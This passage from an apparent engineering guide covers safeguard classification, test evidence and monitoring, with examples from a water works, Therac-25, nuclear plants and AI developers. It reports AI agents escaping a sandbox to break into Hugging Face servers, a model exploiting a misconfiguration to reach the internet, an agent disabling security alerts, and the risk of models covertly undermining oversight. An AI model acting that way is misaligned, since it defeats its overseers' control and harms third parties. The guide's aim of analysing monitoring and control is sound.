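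Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose a pair of models. They compressed two models' responses together to measure how much their writing patterns had in common, then tested the same 38 models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their measure of shared errors, where zero is chance level, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

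These findings matter for a model that monitors a similar model. Suppose a second language model answers each of the agent's questions itself and raises an alert when the two answers differ. The monitor misses an agent's error only if it makes the same one. If the monitor is wrong on 10% of questions, each question has three possible wrong answers, and the two models' errors are independent, the monitor would repeat about 3% of the agent's mistakes (0.10 × 1/3).

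But questions that are hard for the agent are probably hard for the monitor too. If the monitor is wrong on half the questions the agent gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it misses 30% of the agent's mistakes. That is nine times as many, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. The 50% is invented, and the 60% comes from exam questions, not chlorine dosing, so neither belongs in a real safety case. The author needs to measure the monitor's miss rate on errors this agent actually makes.

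Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one model graded others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models related to it, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A developer who used such a grader would underestimate the agent's error rate, and the same shared errors would also weaken the monitor.

Some monitors may do better, because checking a plan is often easier than making one. A monitor with its own chlorine reading can notice an overdose even if it reasons the same way as the agent.

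### What failure-free tests can support

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, an engineer needs enough trials that a safeguard as bad as p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

A claim of one failure in 100 needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If the safeguard fails once during the tests, the second claim needs about 47,000 trials.

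A test rig that sends the dose filter one command a second would finish 30,000 trials in just over eight hours, whereas that many real overdose commands would take 3,000 years to occur at the works. The monitor and the operator are much harder to test. To support the works' target of one missed wrong dose in 105, staff would need about 316 realistic drills without a miss. At one drill a week, that would take six years, and by then the operators would probably recognise the drills.

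Testing cannot confirm the most demanding reliability targets in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Adding more versions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three programs run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million inputs. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to one in 100. To find the actual figure, an engineer would have to test how often pairs of programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the voting system directly.

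Fixing faults as they appear also brings smaller and smaller gains. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that, for a military-style command and control system, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times as long after 130. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

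According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level, but another part of the standard notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

#### When the trials stop being representative

The 3/p rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

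Suppose the dose filter handles 30,000 test commands correctly, all drawn from the agent's past behaviour. One command in 50,000 uses a unit that the filter can't read, so there is a 55% chance that the tests include none. The supplier then updates the agent, and 2% of its overdose commands now use that unit. The filter hasn't changed and its test report is still accurate, but it now misses one overdose command in 50, which is 200 times the failure rate that the tests seemed to support.

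An adversary breaks the assumption more completely, because an adversary's inputs are not a sample of ordinary use. If a learned filter blocks all but one in a million wordings of a harmful request, an attacker who tries 10,000 wordings a day will find one that works in about 100 days on average. The attacker can then reuse that wording, so the filter's failure probability for that attacker is 100% until someone fixes it. Tests by skilled attackers can provide useful evidence of how much effort a bypass takes, but they don't give a probability of failure on demand.

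### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in Canada and the United States, and at least three of them died as a result.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. In an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. The manufacturer, AECL, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

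In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software didn't register the correction properly, and the strong beam came on without the target. In Yakima, Washington, a different fault was responsible. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and on those passes the program skipped a safety check.

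The Therac-20 contained the first of these faults too. At a teaching hospital, students who entered unusual sequences of settings sometimes blew its fuses, but nobody received an overdose because the hardware interlocks shut the machine down. The interlocks also hid the fault, so the Therac-20's good record was weak evidence that its software was safe without the interlocks.

AECL's 1983 fault tree left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. The omission was easy to miss because the tree still included computer failures caused by faulty hardware, and gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed this made the machine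 at least 100,000 times safer, but four more patients received overdoses.

An author who removes a hardware safeguard should therefore reclassify the software it backed up. If the works took out the pump limiter, overdose commands that got past the filter would reach the water 100 times as often, and the filter's old test results would no longer be enough. The repairs to the Therac-25 eventually included a hardware shutdown circuit independent of the software.

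### Digital protection systems in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have had to decide what to require when a computer takes over shutting down a reactor. A shared software fault could disable every channel of such a system during an accident.

American policy since 1993 has been to assume that a shared fault disables the plant's digital protection system. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, an analyst checks whether the plant can still cope without that system. If it can't, the plant needs a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This backup doesn't need the highest safety grade if it is good enough for the job. Operators also need displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the computer system and different from it in design.

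In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to let an applicant use a risk assessment to justify other measures, including having no diverse automatic backup. The staff's review guidance, revised in 2024, also lets an applicant rule out a shared fault in a device simple enough to test with every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states.

British regulators put more weight on limiting how much reliability can be claimed. In its 2014 safety principles, which it was redrafting in 2026, ONR says that claims for common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. That limit is for simple systems, and complex or new ones may justify only one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. A group of mostly European regulators has also agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

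These limits are judgements rather than measurements, but they affect what a plant has to build. Suppose a reactor needs protection that fails no more than once in 10 million demands. A computer system limited to one failure in 10,000 can't provide it, however many identical channels it has. Adding a separate system that fails once in 1,000 demands could meet the target if the two systems were independent.

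Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system built from magnetic logic instead of programmable computers. When British regulators assessed the EPR, the reactor design now being built at Hinkley Point, they objected that its control and protection systems depended too heavily on computers. The designers added a non-computerised safety system in response.

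A water works doesn't need reactor-grade protection, but it can use the same reasoning. A safety case author can assume that every copy of the dosing software is wrong in the same way at the same moment, then check which safeguards remain. At the works, the pump limiter would still protect against an overdose, but no automatic safeguard would remain against a slow drift.

### Buncefield and the failures of hardware

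Hardware can also fail silently and from shared causes. At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

The tank had a gauge that showed its level and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck at about 3 a.m., when the tank was about two-thirds full, and petrol began to overflow about two and a half hours later. Several alarms took their readings from the gauge, so they failed with it. The switch didn't operate either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but nobody had fitted one because the people who installed and used the switch didn't understand what the padlock was for.

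Neither failure fits the model of hardware wearing out at a predictable rate. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff had kept freeing it without fixing the cause. The missing padlock was a systematic failure, equally certain to disable the switch on any day. It was also latent, meaning that nobody would notice it until they tested the switch or needed it.

Electrical hardware can also fail from a shared cause. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, two circuit breakers that should each have been able to shut down the reactor both failed to open on an automatic signal, largely because of poor maintenance. Operators shut it down by hand. The same failure had occurred three days earlier but gone unnoticed because an operator had shut down the reactor manually.

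Littlewood and Strigini warn that switching from software to hardware usually doesn't solve the problem of design faults. If a job is complicated, a hardware version can be as hard to check as a program. They accept, however, that building in hardware may discourage unnecessary complexity. A thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms has fewer ways to go wrong than one with a processor, although it does less.

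Software has advantages over the Buncefield gauge. Petrol was entering a tank of about 6,000 cubic metres at some 550 cubic metres an hour, so the level should have risen by roughly 9% of capacity every hour. A program that compared the flow with the level could have raised an alarm within minutes. Software can also check whether readings are still arriving, test itself every second, and report its own faults. The checking program at the water works does this for the dose filter.

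Engineers can also repair software quickly. Once they have corrected how the filter handles an unfamiliar unit, they can update every copy the same afternoon, whereas replacing a badly designed valve across a company's plants could take months. But a faulty update spreads just as fast. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which staff had to repair one at a time.

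### How the classification should change

A safeguard's hazard role doesn't depend on what it is made of. A valve, a program and a language model that each stop an overdose all have a preventive role. The differences are in how much credit a second copy earns, what evidence can support a failure rate, and what makes that evidence out of date:

| | Hardware | Conventional software | Learned model |
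| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of an identical copy | Protects against wear and chance damage | Protects against a failed computer | Protects against a failed computer and some variation between runs |
| Evidence for a failure rate | Records from similar parts, and regular tests | Careful development, and either complete tests or representative trials | Representative trials, including errors made by the system it watches |
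| Main reasons to repeat the work | Missed tests, repairs, a harsher environment | New code, new settings, new kinds of input | All of those for software, plus retraining, a supplier's update or a new method of attack |

Simple software can sometimes be tested on every possible input instead of a sample. If the dose filter accepts only 65,536 possible numbers in eight possible units, there are 524,288 commands, and a rig that sends 100 a second can try them all in about an hour and a half. If the filter also keeps no memory of earlier commands, the result covers everything it can receive while it is running normally, including commands from an attacker. This is a good reason to keep the filter simple and to make it refuse any unit it doesn't recognise.

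Engineers cannot test a language model on every text it might read. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that random testing, attacks by testers and similar methods give very low confidence in a learned component because engineers don't understand in detail how it works. They recommend surrounding it with a simpler guard that engineers can check thoroughly, or with a secondary component developed independently. The guard gives the safety case stronger support. Adding an independently developed component almost certainly makes a system more reliable, they say, but it is very difficult to show by how much in a particular system.

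The language model that monitors the agent's reasoning at the works should therefore get safety status if the safety case relies on its flags. It should get no credit in the calculation, however, until someone has tested it on the agent's own errors. Those errors are rare in operation, so engineers would have to provoke them in a copy of the system. If the monitor caught all 59 errors in a representative set, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20. The claim would lapse when a supplier updated the monitor or the agent's model, and the works would have to rely on its other safeguards until the engineers had repeated the test.

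An author also has to check whether anything labelled "hardware" contains software. Many modern sensors, relays and valve controllers contain small programs, and two devices of the same model usually run the same program. If the works replaced its hard-wired pump limiter with a programmable one, the name in the inventory might stay the same, but a second limiter running the same program would not protect against a mistake in that program. The author should then reclassify the limiter as software and check whether it shares code, settings or a supplier's update with the dose filter.

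## Recording the classification, testing it and reviewing it

The team at the water works has concluded that the log deserves as much testing as the dose filter. An engineer who joins next year will see only a component called "log" and will probably treat it as an ordinary log unless somebody has written down the reasoning. The safety case therefore needs a register with an entry for each component that has safety status.

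### The register entry

The log's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the log |
| --- | --- |
| Component | Readings database, including its link to the chlorine sensor |
| Hazards | Water leaves the works with more than 3 or less than 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre |
| Role | Chains A and B: part of detection that needs a human, because the monitor reads from it. Afterwards: record for deciding which streets to warn. In the safety case: source of the filter's miss rate |
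| Grade | Criticality index 2 under MIL-STD-882E; fifty hours of testing |
| Dependencies | Sensor, network, disk space, login key, clock |
| Evidence | A year of weekly tests and outage records: unavailable 2% of the time |
| Owner | The instrument engineer, by name, and a named deputy |
| Permitted outage | Four hours, with a hand reading of the sensor every ten minutes; after that, a fixed dose |
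| Conditions for reclassification | A new agent, a new way to send dose commands, a monitor wired directly to the sensor, removal of the filter or limiter, or any wrong dose in the pipe |

The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the works to a fixed dose. OpenAI proposed a similar rule in September 2026, in guidelines for training its most capable models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior managers in charge of a training run should be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account.

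The outage rule requires a reading every ten minutes because of the timing in the hazard chain. Badly dosed water passes the valve after 30 minutes, and the operator may need 15 minutes to close it. With a reading every ten minutes, the valve closes after 25 minutes at worst. With a reading every 20 minutes, it could close after 35 minutes, which is too late. The entry should also limit total outage time, since 2% of a year is only about 175 hours, or 44 four-hour outages.

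The entry supports one step in the argument. The safety case claims that the works stops 88% of the wrong doses that enter the water, a figure that assumes the log is available 98% of the time. The log's test records are the evidence for the 98%. If they showed 90% instead, detection would stop only 81% of wrong doses, and the expected rate of harm would rise from once in about 80 years to once in about 50. (Installing an automatic valve would reopen this entry.)

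Components without safety status also need an entry in the record, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether they were excluded deliberately or overlooked. For the invoice program, one sentence giving the reason is enough.

### Latent failures and test intervals

If the log stops completely, the monitor reports that it has no data and somebody repairs the log. But the log might instead keep supplying the last reading it stored, which is a latent failure like the missing padlock at Buncefield. The monitor would then compare the same normal reading with its limits every minute and raise no alert.

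A latent fault is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If silent faults occur λ times a year and staff test every T years, then

average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

For a log with one silent fault a year, this gives:

| Test interval | Average unavailability |
| --- | --- |
| Day | 0.1% |
| Week | 1% |
| Month | 4% |

(The formula works only when faults are rare compared with tests. For a yearly test it gives 50%, but the true figure is 37%.)

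Suppose half of the log's 2% downtime comes from silent faults, which staff check for every week, and the other half from planned maintenance. Testing monthly instead of weekly would mean 40 fewer tests a year, but the log would be unavailable about 5% of the time, and the expected rate of harm would rise by about a quarter.

Which faults a test can detect may matter more than how often staff run it. If the weekly test finds only four in five of the log's silent faults, and the rest last until a yearly inspection, silent faults make the log unavailable about 10% of the time. Testing every day instead would hardly change that figure, so staff would do better to find out what the weekly test misses.

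The formula doesn't apply to a programming fault present from the start. But many failures of logs and monitors begin at a particular moment, when a disk fills up, a key expires or an engineer edits a setting. An AI agent can also cause such a failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts.

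### Test inputs, heartbeats and counts

The most direct test is to send a known input through the whole chain. At the works, a technician could run a sample with 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre past the sensor and check that an alert reaches the duty operator within two minutes. Typing a 4 into the database would be quicker but would bypass the sensor and the network. The technician should also run a sample with too little chlorine, because slow drifts account for about 95% of the expected harm. The works should use a fixed dose during the test, in case the agent reacts to the false readings. Afterwards, someone should confirm that the sensor is measuring the real water again.

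A recorded incident can also serve as a test input. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped from a security evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox.

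A replay tests whether a monitor flags recorded behaviour, but not whether the monitor would have been running at the time. The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains, so even a perfect monitor would have raised no alert. The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

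A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The log could send one every minute, and a separate program could alert the operator after three missed signals. But a heartbeat shows only that the part sending it is running, so a log that repeats an old reading may still send its heartbeat on time. The monitor should also reject any reading more than five minutes old, and warn the operator if the reading stays exactly the same for an hour, since real chlorine levels fluctuate slightly.

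The third method is to compare counts from separate sources. The agent sets the dose every five minutes, so the pump should receive 288 commands a day. If the pump counts 288 and the log has 276, twelve commands are missing from the log. Twelve missing in a row suggest an hour's outage, while twelve scattered through the day may mean the log can't record a certain kind of command. For an AI service, staff can compare the number of requests sent to the model with the number the filter checked. That comparison would probably have exposed the gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms on its first day.

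Matching counts show that a monitor received the traffic, but not that it classified the traffic correctly, so someone also has to review a sample of what the monitor passed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system whose first stage screens a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this stage for further review. If the first stage has missed 14 cases of misbehaviour, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one. With 60 misses, the chance is 95%. Sampling is good at revealing a common kind of miss but would usually overlook a single serious one.

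### OpenAI's response times and safety cases

The time limits OpenAI published for its monitoring in 2026 are a useful example of performance standards for an AI developer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the limits set in August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The activity is therefore paused if staff can't decide in time, whereas in many review queues it continues until someone proves that there is a problem.

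The September guidelines recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor triggers a halt, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its later requests. Output stops within 35 seconds rather than immediately because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

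The time limits cover different parts of one chain:

| Step | Stated limit |
| --- | --- |
| Time between checks on an agent's work | 30 minutes (planned) |
| From a concern to an alert | 30 minutes |
| From an alert to a decision | 30 minutes |
| From a halt order to no further output | 35 seconds |

Together they allow just over 90 minutes. That would have been easily fast enough in the Hugging Face incident, but far too slow for an agent that deletes a database in five minutes. A safety case that quoted only the 35 seconds would mislead readers about how quickly OpenAI can respond to a hazard.

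In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which is much less than 90 minutes in total. This single success shows that the chain from monitoring to human review can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

Two features of Control Room make it easier to classify. OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models because individual research programs change too often to host critical protections, so only one central service needs safety status, rather than every research program. It also "fails closed": jobs can't get any output from a model if Control Room is down, so its loss is obvious at once. A water treatment works can fail closed only if it has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping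 the chlorine pump whenever the log failed would cause underdosing, but switching to a fixed dose would not.

A job that never contacts Control Room would be outside its protection. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

Raj also reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. OpenAI now trains its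 most capable models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

In the same post, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. The same monitor could therefore deserve a higher grade during training than after release, so its register entry should record the two stages separately.

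### Changes that should reopen an entry

When a new model replaces an old one, the entry for every component that watches or restricts the old model should be reopened. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear example from July 2026. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before allowing limited use again. At the works, a monitor designed for an agent that decides every five minutes might need similar changes for one that plans a week of doses.

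A new user group can change the demands on a safeguard even if the model stays the same. The works' engineers might ask the agent only routine questions, while contractors who don't know the plant might ask it to try unusual doses. The filter's 5% miss rate was measured on the engineers' commands and may not hold for commands from the contractors.

A new route to the model or the equipment can bypass a safeguard that still works as well as before. For example, if staff add a tablet app that sends the agent's commands straight to the pump, and a fifth of overdose commands take this route, the filter still stops 95% of the overdose commands it receives. But the share of all overdose commands that reach the pump rises from 5% to 24% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05).

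A team can easily overlook the removal of another safeguard because the component it classified hasn't changed. If the works took out the pump limiter, 0.6 wrong doses a year would reach the log and monitor instead of 0.105, and the expected rate of harm would rise to once in 14 years. The log's risk achievement worth would still be 8.5, so a team that looked only at the importance measures would see no reason to reopen the log's entry.

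The team should reopen a register entry after an incident even if nobody was hurt. Suppose the operator catches an overdose because a colleague at the pump smells chlorine. The monitor and the log have still failed on demand. The team should record that failure and check whether the 10% miss rate for the monitor and operator is still credible.

These triggers work only if the owners of the affected register entries hear about the change, and the engineer who updates the agent may never have read the register. The works can add the five changes as yes/no questions to the form that engineers already use to request a modification, and send any form with a "yes" to those owners before the change takes effect.

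### Monitoring in Anthropic's misalignment argument

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The argument has eight main claims and relies on monitoring in two ways.

Anthropic first relies on monitoring to catch harmful behaviour. It claims that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For most reversible harms from internal use, it reasons that a model that tried to cause harm would probably do so more than once, that many of the attempts would take place where monitors were running, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then act in time. If monitors cover 80% of the activity and flag half of the attempts within it, and if misses are independent, they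 would miss any one attempt 60% of the time but would miss all of five attempts only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

Anthropic also treats the absence of observed harm as evidence. It has not seen severe misalignment across a wide range of situations in earlier models it trained in similar ways, and infers that the newer models probably don't have it either. This inference is sound only if the monitoring and tests would have revealed such a problem. Anthropic supports that condition with its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to deliberately undermine oversight). The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

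Relying on the same monitoring twice makes the conclusion very sensitive to its quality. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and monitoring would miss the problem 5% of the time. If the monitors report nothing, the chance of a problem falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

If the monitors also miss 5% of harmful actions, the chance that a problem exists and the next harmful action gets through is about 0.03%. If both miss rates are really 50%, the chance of a problem after a clean record is 5.3%, and the combined figure is 2.6%. A tenfold rise in the miss rates therefore makes the combined figure about 95 times as high.

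A register entry for this monitoring should list both roles. A monitor that Anthropic has just switched on could catch future harm, but it would provide no evidence about how a model behaved before then. The entry should therefore record the dates and places each monitor covered, as well as its current accuracy.

On 20 October, METR, the independent evaluation organisation, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is also that the risk was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public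 version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication check.

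Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but give different reasons for it, and the reasons determine the classification. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, monitoring contributes less to the present rating than Anthropic suggests. But a more capable model could remove that protection, and the same rating would then depend much more on monitoring. Anthropic would need better evidence about its monitors before using such a model, because it could no longer rely on limited capabilities while gathering that evidence.

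### Signs of a wrong classification

A reviewer seldom has time to repeat the whole analysis, but can find many errors by taking a number from the argument and listing the components that produce it. If the calculation includes 98% for the log and the register has no entry for the log, the register is wrong. Other signs are visible in the entries themselves:

- The role field contains only a verb such as "records" or "displays", with no hazard and no account of what follows if the component fails.
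- The reason for an exclusion is that "other safeguards exist", but the author doesn't name them, or names one that the register also excludes.
- The argument multiplies the failure rates of two components that have the same model, settings file or login key in their dependency fields.
- The evidence is older than the current model.
- The permitted outage is longer than the hazard takes to cause harm, and nothing replaces the component in the meantime.

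A perfect test record also deserves suspicion. If the log has one silent fault a year on average, there is a 37% chance of a year without any, but only a 5% chance of three such years in a row. After three years of weekly tests without a failure, either the faults are probably rarer than the team assumed or the test doesn't detect them. The reviewer can check the test by creating a fault in a copy of the system and seeing whether the test detects it.

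The reviewer should also ask the people who use the component what they would do if it failed. If the duty operator would wait until Monday to report that the log had stopped, the four-hour limit would not be followed in practice. Conversely, if staff would come in on a Saturday night to repair a "dashboard" with no safety status, they are probably already relying on it as a safeguard.
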